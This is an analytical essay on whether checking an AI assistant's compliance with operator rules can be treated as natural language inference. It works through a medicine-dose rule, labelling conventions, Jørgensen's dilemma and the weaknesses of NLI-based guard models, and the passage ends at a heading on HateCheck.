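# Can checking rule compliance be reduced to textual entailment?

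## Textual entailment, behavioural rules and the claimed reduction

Textual entailment holds between two texts when a typical reader of the first, the premise, would infer that the second, the hypothesis, is most likely true. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling premise-hypothesis pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Researchers developed the task on news stories, photo captions and similar everyday prose.

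Companies that run AI assistants face a question that looks much the same when they check whether a response broke one of their rules about what the assistant must or must not do. One such rule might be "The assistant must not recommend a dose of a prescription medicine, unless the operator has said that the user is a clinician." (The operator is the business that builds a product on the assistant and writes its standing instructions.) Suppose a member of the public asks a general-purpose chat app about high blood pressure, the operator's instructions never mention clinicians, and the assistant replies, "Take 10 mg of lisinopril once a day." Lisinopril is a prescription medicine, so the reply clearly breaks the rule. The proposed reduction would catch this by taking the response as the premise and a sentence stating the violation as the hypothesis, then testing for entailment.

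Entailment is attractive mostly because it saves labelling and compute. A classifier that catches dose recommendations needs labelled examples of them, and when the company adds a rule about, say, naming private individuals, it needs a new labelled set. An entailment test needs only a new sentence. It also takes little compute. BERT-Large, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt for NLI, has about 340 million parameters and returns its scores in one pass without writing any text. An LLM judge, meaning a general language model prompted to decide whether a response meets a rule, is usually far larger. The compute saving shrinks as the rulebook grows, because every rule requires another pass over the response, but the approach is appealing enough that developers have built guard models (separate models that screen prompts or responses) on entailment.

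### What counts as entailment

The hope for a reusable component dates from the first Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenge, which Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini organised in 2005 for PASCAL, a European research network. In the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), they looked forward to entailment "engines" that many applications could share. A question-answering system, for instance, could turn the question "What does Peugeot manufacture?" into the hypothesis "Peugeot manufactures cars" and look for a text that entails it, such as a report of a visit to Peugeot's renovated car factory.

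Their definition was deliberately informal. A text (T) entails a hypothesis (H) if people who read both in the usual way could infer what H means from what T means. Later work mostly quotes the version published in 2006, which *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* repeats. In that version, entailment holds if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". Both versions assume an ordinary command of language and common background knowledge.

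Logical entailment is a different relation from textual entailment. As Pavlick and Kwiatkowski put it in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, one sentence logically entails another only if the second is true in every possible world in which the first is true. Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment*, show that each relation can hold without the other. "There are Algerians in Paris" does not logically entail "There are Algerians in France", since Paris could have ended up in another country, yet any reader would draw the inference. Conversely, a self-contradictory text logically entails every sentence, and a set of axioms logically entails theorems that no ordinary reader could see in it, but neither case is textual entailment. Textual entailment looks like the better fit for rule checking, because the fact that lisinopril needs a prescription comes from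 medicine and law and can't be derived from the reply by logic alone.

Korman and colleagues also find fault with the standard definition. Someone who reads that Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath would not typically infer that he is free of ablutophobia, the extreme fear of bathing, because the idea would not occur to them. They conclude that the test should be whether the reader *would be justified* in the inference. The problem with the standard definition mostly doesn't arise in rule checking, because the checker shows the reader the hypothesis. Korman and colleagues allow that Dagan and his co-authors may have had such a reader in mind.

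The other counterexample is harder to dismiss. John enters a raffle with a million tickets. A reader would infer that John most probably lost, but the text doesn't establish that he did, so Korman and colleagues drop "most probably" from the definition. A checker that flagged a reply because most replies on that topic break the rule would be making the same kind of inference, and the company could not tell a user who asked what the reply had done wrong.

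Datasets have differed in how certain an inference must be to count as entailment. Under the 2005 guidelines, annotators were to accept inferences that were very probable, even if they were not certain. A text about a cardinal killed in a shootout in May 1993 therefore counted as entailing that he died in 1993, although he might have lingered until 1994. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a corpus of 570,152 pairs. Crowdworkers saw a photo caption and wrote three more: one that was "definitely a true description of the photo", one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) kept "definitely" for the follow-up corpus MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of speech and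 writing. Its annotators had to write a sentence that was "definitely correct", using the premise and what they knew about the world. *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017) returned to a looser instruction, "definitely (or very probably)".

The difference would show in a reply such as "10 mg once a day is the usual starting dose." The assistant very probably recommended a dose, but annotators could reasonably disagree about whether it definitely did. A model trained on their labels would learn whichever standard they had applied.

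Entailment datasets can also leave out disputed pairs, whereas a company checking its traffic for rule compliance has to judge even the cases on which reviewers would disagree. In the 2005 challenge, two judges agreed on roughly 80% of the pairs. The organisers discarded the rest and then removed others that seemed controversial, dropping about a third of the original examples in all. MultiNLI kept its hard pairs, and all five annotators agreed on only 58.2% of the pairs that went through validation.

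### How an NLI model scores a pair

An NLI model processes the two texts together. In *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) used the usual arrangement for BERT, joining premise and hypothesis into a single sequence with a special marker at the front and another between the two texts. BERT turns every item into a vector, and the vector for the front marker goes to a small classifier. Because the network processes one sequence, it can compare each word of the hypothesis with each word of the premise. Their simplest baseline, which added up the word vectors of each text separately before comparing the two, labelled 49.6% of MultiNLI's development pairs correctly, against 86.6% for BERT-Large.

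The classifier produces three raw scores, one per label. A function called softmax turns these into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the three. Suppose the premise is "The assistant told the user to take 10 mg of lisinopril once a day" and the hypothesis is "The assistant recommended a dose of a prescription medicine". With invented scores, the arithmetic runs like this:

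| Label | Raw score | *e* to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.79 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.18 |
| Contradiction | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Sum | | 9.41 | 1 (before rounding) |

A checker then needs a threshold. At 0.5 it would flag this reply, and at 0.9 it would let it pass.

Training adjusts the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the label annotators chose for each pair. The 0.79 therefore estimates how annotators following a particular set of instructions would label the pair. It does not measure how serious the violation is. It is also not a safe guide to how many reviewers would agree, because Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that the uncertainty of NLI models from 2019 did not match the pattern of disagreement among people.

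### Three claims of different strength

People who say that rule checking "is just entailment" may mean any of three things.

The *format claim* is that anyone can write a compliance check as a premise and a hypothesis. The *same-relation claim* is that a competent reviewer would find a violation exactly when a typical reader would infer the violation hypothesis from the text supplied. The *ready-made claim* is that an existing NLI model, trained on pairs like those in MultiNLI, can already check compliance.

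Rule compliance checking can be put in the format of textual entailment if the hypothesis may be "this response violates the rule". This is almost uninformative, because every yes-or-no question about a text can be put in that format. "This essay deserves a pass" and "this contract is void in Ohio" are also hypotheses, but nobody would conclude that marking essays and practising contract law are forms of textual entailment. The difficulty is in judging whether the response violates the rule, which requires knowing which rule is at issue, what it covers and whether an exception applies. Including the rule in the premise identifies it, but the reader must still work out its coverage and exceptions.

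There is even some doubt whether the bare response can entail that hypothesis. Readers of the sentence "All your base are belong to us" infer that its author is not a native English speaker. Korman and colleagues deny that this is textual entailment, because readers infer it from the bad grammar and not from what the sentence states. "Take 10 mg of lisinopril once a day" is similar. It is an instruction about tablets, and that it breaks somebody's rule is a fact about the reply. This is easy to fix by making the premise a report of the exchange, as in the worked example ("The assistant told the user to take…"). The report states what the assistant did, so it can entail a hypothesis about what the assistant did in the ordinary way. It also replaces a command, which is neither true nor false, with a statement that can be true. But a hypothesis with real content now has to describe the forbidden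 act itself, and somebody has to write that description.

The other two claims do have content, and either can be false while the other is true. Rule compliance might involve the same relation as textual entailment, but existing models might recognise it badly. Or the relations might differ in principle while an off-the-shelf model does well enough on one company's fairly uniform traffic, and an engineer might be satisfied with that.

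### What the stronger claims need

The same-relation claim depends on the first five assumptions below, and the ready-made claim also depends on the sixth. These assumptions are premises of an argument, so they are numbered to distinguish them from the premise of an entailment pair.

1. *Someone can restate the rule as a sentence that is true exactly when a response breaks it.* For the dose rule a first attempt might be: "The assistant recommended a dose of a prescription medicine, and the operator had not said that the user is a clinician." That looks fine until a reply quotes the dose printed on the packet and reviewers have to decide whether quoting is recommending.

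2. *The inference to that sentence is of a kind that entailment covers.* A reply can recommend a dose without using any word like "recommend", and the reader may need pharmaceutical knowledge to notice.

3. *The text supplied settles the matter.* The lisinopril reply breaks the rule in the general-purpose app. In an app whose operator has written that all users are hospital doctors, the same words comply. Extra text can cancel an entailment in ordinary reading too, as Korman and colleagues show with a passage from *The Giving Tree*. It states that the tree was happy, and then continues: "But not really."

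4. *One sentence can test a rule with several conditions.* Under the 2005 guidelines a pair fails if any part of the hypothesis goes beyond what the text supports. The clause about the operator therefore needs support of its own, and the only support available is an absence, namely that the instructions contain nothing about clinicians.

5. *A three-way label is the verdict that the company wants.* "Entailment" maps onto "violation" easily enough. The other two labels are awkward. Bowman and colleagues point out that "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences describe the same event, and is otherwise neutral to it. A harmless reply about the weather could likewise come out as a contradiction of the violation hypothesis or as neutral to it, depending on the convention. Neutral also covers the cases in which a reader simply cannot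 tell, and a company may want to treat those quite differently from harmless ones.

6. *The model really relates the two texts.* This applies to a model trained on entailment pairs and equally to one that receives a rule and a response. A model that gave a high score to any reply containing "mg" would catch the lisinopril case, and would also flag a reply about the sodium in a tin of soup.

### The dispute over implicature and world knowledge

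Premise 2 depends on a question that researchers argued over as soon as the 2005 definition appeared. Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch asked in the title of a paper that year whether textual inference can be "defined or circumscribed". According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, the three wanted a tighter definition that would limit how much world knowledge may enter an inference and would separate entailment from implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without stating it and could deny having said.

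Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that researchers should not prescribe which inferences are allowed. He argued that annotation should come naturally to untrained people, and that language technology should model the inferences people make in practical settings, including implicatures. In the abstract of his talk that April, *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning, 2006), he described the task as drawing conclusions "as a human would", using whatever common sense that takes. Both sides agreed that "inference" was a better name for the task than "entailment".

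One pair from the 2005 data illustrates the concern Zaenen and her co-authors raised. The text describes Yemen as an Arab, Islamic and independent sovereign state, the hypothesis is that Yemen's national language is Arabic, and the official label is entailment. Most readers would draw that conclusion, but largely from what they already believed about Arab countries.

No formal consensus followed, but Pavlick and Kwiatkowski observe that the field drifted towards Manning's position, since the large datasets prioritised natural judgements over rigorous guidelines. The field came closer to settling which kinds of inference count than how certain they must be. SNLI and MultiNLI let annotators use their knowledge of the world, as Manning wanted, but told them to write something "definitely" true.

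Rule checking needs entailment to include implicature, as Manning argues. Consider the reply "Most people with readings like yours do well on 10 mg of lisinopril a day." It is literally a statement about most people, but any user would take it as advice. A company that forbids dose recommendations surely means to forbid this one, since otherwise rephrasing a recommendation would be enough to get around the rule. If entailment excluded implicature, premise 2 would fail for a large and predictable class of violations.

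Including implicature makes labels less consistent, though, because a reader may or may not take up what a sentence suggests. Jeretič and colleagues set out the standard case, in which "Jo ate some of the cake" suggests that Jo did not eat all of it. The pair is neutral in logic and an entailment in ordinary conversation, but the speaker can add "In fact, Jo ate all of it" without self-contradiction. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) lists implicature among the causes of split annotations. Its example is a premise about "some of the most authentic papyrus", which makes the hypothesis false or true depending on whether the reader takes "some" to mean "some but not all". Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed each of about 500 pairs to 50 people and found that disagreement very often persisted as they collected more ratings. So the broad definition counts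 the veiled recommendation as entailment, but in the kind of case where "what a typical reader would infer" is least settled.

A broad definition also does little to support the ready-made claim, because it does not by itself ensure that the training data include implied meanings. Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) report in *Entailed Between the Lines* that a model trained on MultiNLI recognised 96.5% of explicit entailments but only 52.8% of implied ones.

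If entailment may draw on world knowledge, we have to decide whose knowledge to assume, which is difficult. Korman and colleagues consider the sentence "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green", which entails the same sentence with the chemical formula in place of the name, but only for chemists. They conclude that entailment is relative to a group of readers. The typical reader of a chat app may not know whether lisinopril needs a prescription, so even the plain violation is doubtful relative to that reader, though it is obvious relative to pharmacists. Specifying pharmacists would not be enough for a reply that recommends 2 mg of melatonin at bedtime. Melatonin is sold without a prescription in the United States but needs one in Britain, so whoever writes the rule would have to specify the country too.

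## Turning a rule into a hypothesis

The same-relation claim requires restating each rule as a sentence that is true exactly when a response breaks it (premise 1). This is easy for a rule about subject matter. A company that forbids its assistant from discussing sport can use the hypothesis "this text is about sport", and researchers have tested hypotheses of that kind since 2019. The dose rule is harder to restate because it forbids an act, has an exception, and is an order, which is neither true nor false.

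### Labels as hypotheses

Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, wanted a classifier that could apply a label without having seen any examples of it. Conventional classifiers turn each label into an index number, so "sport" might become class 3 and the model never processes the word. Yin and colleagues used the text as the premise and turned the label into a hypothesis with the templates "this text is about ?" for topics, "this text expresses ?" for emotions, and "the people there need ?" for emergencies. They filled each gap first with the label's name and then with its definition from WordNet, an electronic dictionary, so "shelter" also became "a structure that provides privacy and protection from danger". The label applied if the model predicted entailment for either version. They argued that text classification "is essentially a textual entailment problem".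 *Uncovering Agendas* (2024) later used the same method to detect the agendas behind social media posts.

The templates produce three kinds of hypothesis. "The people there need shelter" is about the situation the text describes, as in ordinary entailment. "This text is about sport" is about the text itself. "This text expresses anger" is about what the author was doing in writing it. The dose rule needs a hypothesis of this third kind, because recommending is also something an author does. All three kinds fit the format, but that doesn't show that a model can judge them all.

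In *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021) found that the models often weren't using what they had learned about entailment. They tested plain BERT, which had been trained to predict whether one passage follows another but never on entailment pairs. It sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics with 50.6% accuracy. Their best overall MultiNLI-trained model reached 49.1%, and the model that Yin and colleagues had released reached 37.9%. Entailment training helped somewhat with classifying emotions, but no system scored above 25 out of 100 on that task.

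The results were also unstable. Ma and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI five times with different settings and random seeds. All five models scored between 90.0% and 90.8% on MultiNLI, but they ranged from 26.9% to 50.2% on the Yahoo topics. A company that picked its model by MultiNLI score could have ended up with any of them. Picking the model by its score on labelled examples of the target task narrowed the range to between 44.2% and 51.7%, but entailment was supposed to make such examples unnecessary.

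Ma and colleagues then shuffled the words of the inputs. The accuracy of the MultiNLI-trained model rose by 1.6 points on the Yahoo topics and by 2.7 on news topics, but fell by 6.4 on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Word order matters little for deciding whether a text is about medicine, but it matters a great deal for the dose rule, because "Take 10 mg, do not ask your doctor" and "Do not take 10 mg, ask your doctor" contain the same words. These experiments used BERT, so they count against the ready-made claim more for models of that generation than for larger ones. They still show that success with "this text is about X" is weak evidence for success with "the assistant did X".

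### Four castings of the dose rule

Compliance researchers have not always put the response in the premise, and the meaning of the three labels depends on where they put it.

The *violation-hypothesis casting* extends the method of Yin and colleagues. The premise reports the exchange, and the hypothesis is "The assistant recommended a dose of a prescription medicine, and the operator had not said that the user is a clinician." Entailment means the reply breaks the rule, contradiction means the exchange rules out a violation, and neutral means the exchange does not settle whether there was one.

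In the *rule-as-premise casting*, the rule is the premise and the case is the hypothesis. *Cross-Policy Compliance Detection via Question Answering* (Saeidi, Yazdani and Vlachos, 2021) describes this casting for government policies such as the rules on housing benefit, where the case is a description of somebody's circumstances. The policy is the premise because each policy has many such descriptions. Entailment means "complies", contradiction means "does not comply", and neutral means "not enough information".

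Here "entailment" means compliance, which is not its ordinary sense. A reader of the rules on housing benefit, for example, would not infer from them that a particular person has moved house. A model therefore has to learn the new meaning from examples. When Saeidi and colleagues trained a model on SNLI and simply renamed the labels, its accuracy was 0.37, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

Ikhwantri and Marijan (2025), in *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure*, use the same arrangement for the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Their premise is a legal requirement, and their hypothesis is a clause from a data processing agreement, the contract between a company and a firm that handles personal data for it. They label a pair "entailment" if the clause belongs to that requirement and complies with it, and "non-entailment"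 otherwise. In one "entailment" pair, the requirement is that the data firm help the company consult the authorities before risky processing, and the clause is about "fulfilling any Applicable Data Protection Law" at the company's request and expense. A reader could not infer the part about expense from the requirement. Any inference here runs the other way, from a general promise to obey the law to this particular duty.

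A network can still learn the relation. After training on 362,317 pairs, Ikhwantri and Marijan's best model scored 0.87 on F2, a measure that penalises missed cases more than false alarms. This matched the best earlier classifier. Two generative models without this training scored 0.48 and 0.49. So the format works given plenty of labelled GDPR data. But their labels would be useless for the dose rule, because a reply about salt, which has nothing to do with doses, would get the same non-entailment label as the reply that breaks the rule.

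Ikhwantri and Marijan also apply NLI to assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a product meets its requirements, with a main claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. They use each higher statement as the premise and the statement supporting it as the hypothesis. This is also backwards, because a test result is supposed to support the claim that a system is secure, but that claim does not entail a particular test result.

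In the *joint-premise casting*, the rule and the response together form the premise, and the hypothesis is "the response complies with the rule". Entailment means compliance, contradiction means violation, and neutral means the two texts don't settle the question. LLM judges work roughly like this, as do policy-conditioned guards, which are guard models given the text of the rules when they judge. *AdaGuard* (2026) grades such a judge's reasoning with a rubric that treats the judge's understanding of the user's input and of the policy as premises. The rubric tests whether the verdict follows "necessarily" from them, which is stricter than textual entailment, and penalizes assumptions that the policy doesn't support. However, a model given the rule may not use it. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Verdict Without the Rule* that verdicts seldom changed when they deleted, swapped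 or negated the rule.

The *contradiction casting* treats a violation as a conflict between the rule and the text. *Compliance Checking with NLI* (Rabinia and Nygaard, 2022) used it to compare companies' privacy policies with the GDPR. Article 7 gives people the right to withdraw their consent at any time, and one of the test hypotheses was "you have no right to withdraw your consent". A network trained on SNLI gave contradiction a probability of only 0.41. A second network, with more layers and trained on MultiNLI's government texts, gave it 0.99. Because both the network and the training data changed, we can't tell how much each contributed. The second network was much less confident about compliant text, giving "at any time you can withdraw your consent" a probability of 0.59 for entailment and 0.29 for contradiction.

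A privacy policy can contradict the law because both are about people's rights, but an assistant's reply is rarely about what assistants may do. The table below applies the ordinary definition of entailment to four replies, assuming the reader knows what the operator has said about clinicians.

| Reply | Breaks the rule? | Violation hypothesis | Rule as premise | Joint premise ("complies") | Rule against reply |
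|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take 10 mg of lisinopril once a day." | Yes | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Neutral |
| The same words, in an app whose operator has said that all users are doctors | No | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Neutral |
| "AI assistants may recommend doses of prescription medicines to anyone." | No | Neutral or contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Contradiction |
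| "Eating less salt can lower blood pressure." | No | Neutral or contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Neutral |

Taken literally, the rule-as-premise casting gives the same label every time, because nobody can infer from a rule which reply the assistant gave. The contradiction casting misses the violation because the rule and a report of the violation can both be true, just as a road can have a speed limit of 30 while a car on it is going 50. When people say that the lisinopril reply "contradicts" the rule, they mean that it breaks the rule. The contradiction casting also flags a reply that is wrong about the rule but recommends no dose.

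The violation-hypothesis and joint-premise castings agree on all four replies, but they can lead to different decisions when information is missing. If the checker receives the lisinopril reply without the operator's instructions, both castings yield neutral. The company will then release the reply if it flags only replies whose premise entails a violation, but withhold it if it releases only replies whose premise entails compliance. A violation hypothesis also lets a person decide in advance whether quoting the dose on a packet counts as recommending it, whereas a joint premise leaves that interpretation to the model for every reply.

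### Commands and truth

Treating compliance checking as contradiction detection runs into a problem that philosophers have discussed since the 1930s. Contradiction, like logical entailment, depends on truth, because two sentences contradict each other if they cannot both be true. "Close the door!" is neither true nor false, so strictly it cannot entail or contradict anything. Yet some inferences between commands look valid. Hilpinen (2006), in *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions*, repeats an example from the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen, who raised the puzzle in 1937: "Love your neighbor as yourself! Love yourself! (Therefore:) Love your neighbor!" The puzzle, now called Jørgensen's dilemma, has no agreed solution, as one can tell from the title of Karpov's (2013) talk, *Why there was no success in resolving Jörgensen's Dilemma*.

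The dilemma is less of a problem when the rule is a premise than when it is a hypothesis. Hilpinen points out that "Motor vehicles must use the right-hand side of a road" can be an order to drivers or a piece of information about a country's traffic rules. Likewise, the dose rule is an order when the company gives it to the assistant, but when a checker reads it, it is information about what the company requires. Unlike an order, information can be true, so it can support a conclusion. In *Imperatives, Logic of*, Vranas (2010) says it is natural to hold that a factual conclusion follows from a mixture of commands and statements only if it follows from the statements alone. On that principle, the rule would add nothing to a joint premise if it were read as a command.

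The hypothesis must be something a reader can judge true or false, so it can't be a command. The standard reply to the dilemma, which Jørgensen preferred, is to reason about a statement that corresponds to the command. He split a command into an imperative factor, which indicates that somebody is commanding something, and an indicative factor, which describes what they are commanding. "Risto, close the door!" contains the description "Risto closes the door", and ordinary logic applies to that description. For the dose rule, the description is that the assistant recommends no dose of a prescription medicine unless the operator has said that the user is a clinician. A report of the lisinopril reply in the general-purpose app contradicts this description. The violation hypothesis is the description's negation, so the contradiction casting becomes the violation-hypothesis casting.

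Hilpinen thinks Jørgensen picked the wrong statement. In Hilpinen's view, the content of the command is "Risto is required to close the door", and the command makes this true if the speaker has the authority to give it. The disagreement matters little for a checker. "The assistant is required not to recommend a dose" remains true while the assistant is recommending one, so the checker still needs the separate proposition that the rule is broken. Logicians who study obligation have also used a proposition of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* describes a system with a constant V, which marks a violation. In that system, an action is forbidden if performing it necessarily leads to V.

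The standard reply leaves most of the problem unsolved, though, because somebody still has to decide which of the assistant's answers lead to V. The encyclopedia entry calls what remains a "Jörgensenian gap". We still need an account of how a set of norms comes to require something, and of whether a system that requires two things separately also requires them together. Suppose the company also tells the assistant to answer every question about medicines in full, and a member of the public asks how much lisinopril to take. Every possible answer breaks one rule or the other. We could record this correctly with two violation hypotheses, but we still wouldn't know what the company wanted, so somebody has to interpret the rulebook before we can check entailment.

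A true-or-false statement also hides the difference between satisfying a rule and falling under an exception to it. Vranas observes that you satisfy "If it rains, run" by running in the rain, violate it by not running in the rain, and merely *avoid* it if the weather is dry. Likewise, the assistant in an app for doctors avoids the dose rule whether or not it recommends a dose, because the app is an exception to the rule. "The response complies" is true in both cases, satisfying the rule and avoiding it. This is harmless if the company only wants to catch violations, but if it used this hypothesis to measure how often its assistant refrains from recommending doses, the figure from the doctors' app would be too high.

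A checker also cannot establish compliance by testing a weaker sentence that follows from the rule's description. "You post the letter" entails "You post the letter or burn it", so if commands follow the logic of their descriptions, an order to post a letter yields an order that you can satisfy by burning it. This is Ross's paradox, named after the Danish philosopher Alf Ross. Similarly, the description of the rule "The assistant must refer the user to a pharmacist" entails that the assistant refers the user to a pharmacist or recommends a dose. A reply that only recommends a dose makes this weaker sentence true but breaks the rule. If a reply makes the weaker sentence false, however, the checker can conclude that the reply violates the rule, because the original description must be false too.

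*TOD-ProcBench* (2025), a benchmark for assistants that must follow written procedures, goes further and compares commands directly. In one of its methods, a language model finds the instruction that a response seems to follow, then checks whether this instruction and the correct one entail each other. If they do, the response complies. Vranas shows that entailment between conditional instructions, which the benchmark's procedures contain, can't be defined by substituting satisfaction for truth. Under that definition, one instruction would entail another if whoever satisfies the first must also satisfy the second. "If your GRE score is at least 600, apply" seems to entail "If your GRE score is at least 700, apply", but somebody who applies with 650 satisfies only the first, because they don't meet the second's condition. A language model may well judge such pairs sensibly anyway, but then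 it is relying on a looser notion of entailment that nobody has defined for it.

### What a text says and what its author does

The dose rule forbids recommending, but you can't always tell from the words of a reply whether the assistant has recommended anything. Philosophers of language distinguish the content of an utterance from the act the speaker performs with it, and the grammar of a sentence is a poor guide to the act. Vranas notes that "You will now leave" has the form of a statement but can be an order, while "Marry in haste and repent at leisure" has the form of an order but is a remark about marriage.

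Quotation shows most clearly why the hypothesis for a rule against threats must name the agent. Suppose a user pastes in a letter from a neighbour and asks whether it is serious. The assistant answers, "Yes. 'I will burn your house down' is a threat, and you should report it." The reply contains the threat word for word, but the assistant has threatened nobody. A hypothesis about content, such as "Somebody said that they would burn a house down", is true given both the letter and the reply. "This text threatens someone" describes an act and is true only of the letter. The hypothesis should therefore be "The assistant threatened someone." A rule against hate speech needs the same care when a reply quotes hate speech to condemn it.

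The template "this text expresses anger" has the same weakness, since a calm news report may quote a furious speech. For the dose rule, an example might be a user with poor eyesight who sends a photo of a packet and asks what it says. The assistant reads out, "Take one 10 mg tablet daily." Most reviewers would probably not call that a recommendation by the assistant, although it is worded as one.

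This affects the previous section's suggestion that the premise should report the exchange. "The assistant told the user to take 10 mg of lisinopril once a day" makes the violation easy to infer, but only because whoever wrote the report had decided what kind of act it was. If they had described the same reply as "The assistant read out the label", the premise would not have supported the hypothesis. A program that builds premises automatically can't make that decision, so it can safely write only "The user asked … and the assistant replied …", with both texts quoted, and the reader must work out the act from the exchange. People do this all the time, and Manning's broad notion of inference allows it. Premise 1 therefore still holds here, provided that the hypothesis describes an act and the premise includes enough of the conversation to identify it. However, a model trained on photo captions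 will have had few examples of this kind of inference to learn from.

### Rules that require something

The rules so far have been prohibitions, but companies also require their assistants to include things, as in "A reply about a prescription medicine must tell the user to consult a pharmacist." Suppose the assistant writes only "Lisinopril lowers blood pressure by relaxing the blood vessels." The violation hypothesis is "The assistant did not tell the user to consult a pharmacist." But in the entailment datasets, leaving something out of a text does not normally entail that it is absent or false. The caption "A man is riding a bicycle" is neutral towards "There is no dog nearby", because a caption need not mention everything in the photo. By that convention, the reply about lisinopril is neutral towards the violation hypothesis. A checker that flags only entailment will therefore miss this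 violation and nearly all others of the same rule, since an assistant that omits the advice seldom says so.

The violation appears only if the reader treats whatever the reply leaves unstated as absent. Database researchers call this a closed-world assumption. It is reasonable here because the checker has the whole reply and can put "The assistant's entire reply was …" in the premise. It would be wrong in a housing benefit case from Saeidi and colleagues, where the description omits the date of a move. The person did move on some date, so the right label is "not enough information".

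One exchange can call for both treatments of silence. The dose rule makes an exception if the operator *has said* that the user is a clinician. If the operator's complete instructions don't mention clinicians, the exception doesn't apply. If the company had instead written "unless the user is a clinician", the same instructions would leave open whether the exception applies.

A company can avoid the problem by testing the opposite hypothesis, "The assistant told the user to consult a pharmacist", and treating anything other than entailment as a violation. The model then never has to infer an absence. But a model that is bad at recognising implied statements will raise false alarms when checking for a required statement, whereas it would miss violations of a prohibition. For example, it might not recognise "The person who fills your prescription can go through this with you" as advice to consult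 a pharmacist. The neutral label would also probably cover both vague advice, such as "It may be worth talking to someone qualified", and replies that give no advice at all.

Whether something is missing also depends on the whole text, but many entailment tests cover only one piece at a time. The GDPR pairs of Ikhwantri and Marijan each contain a single clause. Another clause in the same agreement may meet a requirement that this one doesn't, so the checker has to go through every clause before reporting an omission. A checker that looks only for contradictions can't find omissions at all. A privacy policy that never mentions the right to withdraw consent doesn't contradict Article 7, even though the article requires companies to tell people about it before they consent.

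### Rules that a program can check by counting

Some rules are about form. "Replies must not exceed 100 words" gives the hypothesis "The reply has more than 100 words", which is true exactly when the reply breaks the rule. Premise 1 clearly holds here, and a checker can answer the question from the text alone, without any knowledge of medicine or of the operator. But people would normally count the words rather than *infer* how many there are, and a few lines of code can count them faster and without error. The same goes for rules that ban bullet points or require valid JSON, a standard data format.

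These rules fall outside textual entailment because entailment depends on what the premise means. "Take 10 mg of lisinopril once a day" and "Take lisinopril daily, 10 mg" recommend the same thing, so both break the dose rule. But they have eight and five words respectively, so a six-word limit would allow only the second. Anyone writing hypotheses can therefore test a rule by asking whether rewording a reply without changing its meaning could change the verdict. If it could, at least part of the rule needs something other than entailment.

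Many rules require both interpretation and counting. To check "A reply may contain at most two sentences of warnings", someone has to identify the warnings, which could be an entailment question about each sentence, and then count them. It makes sense to have the model only identify the warnings and a program count them. Even a pure word limit needs a little interpretation, since somebody has to decide whether "10mg" is one word or two, but after that a program can do the rest.

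## Guard models built on entailment and their errors

Developers have built guards on NLI mostly for hate speech and other harmful content, which a program can't identify by counting. Hate speech usually means abuse that targets people for a characteristic such as their religion, race or disability. A rule against it, like the dose rule, forbids an act. A post can break the rule without using any telltale words, or use many of them without breaking it. These guards are therefore a good test of the ready-made claim, that an existing NLI model can already check compliance.

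### From a hypothesis to a verdict

To use an NLI model as a guard, a developer writes a hypothesis, runs it through the model with the text to be checked, turns the three raw scores into one number, and flags the text if that number reaches a threshold.

Developers treat the neutral label differently when they reduce the model's output to one number. Some keep all three labels and use the entailment probability directly. Others merge neutral and contradiction into a single "not-entailment" label, as Yin and colleagues did and as *Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference* (2023) suggests for simplicity. Adding those two probabilities leaves the entailment probability unchanged. A third approach drops the neutral score and applies softmax to the other two, which can change the result a lot. The table shows this for the violation hypothesis "The assistant recommended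 a dose of a prescription medicine", again with invented scores.

| Reply | Entailment score | Neutral score | Contradiction score | Entailment probability, neutral kept | Entailment probability, neutral dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take 10 mg of lisinopril once a day." | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| "Eating less salt can lower blood pressure." | 0.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 0.05 | 0.73 |

At a threshold of 0.5, a guard that drops the neutral score flags the reply about salt, even though the model scores neutral by far the highest. The guard only tests whether entailment scores higher than contradiction, and either can be higher when a text has little to do with the hypothesis. This seems a bad default for a company whose traffic is mostly harmless.

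Raising the threshold for flagging a reply reduces false alarms but lets more violations through. A company can choose the threshold sensibly only by testing it on labelled replies, and developers who have none tend to default to 0.5.

A guard can also combine several hypotheses. One used as a filter cancels a flag unless the text also entails that hypothesis, which reduces false alarms but risks missing violations. One used as an extra alarm flags texts that don't entail the main hypothesis but do entail the extra one, which has the opposite effect.

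### A hate speech guard on HateCheck

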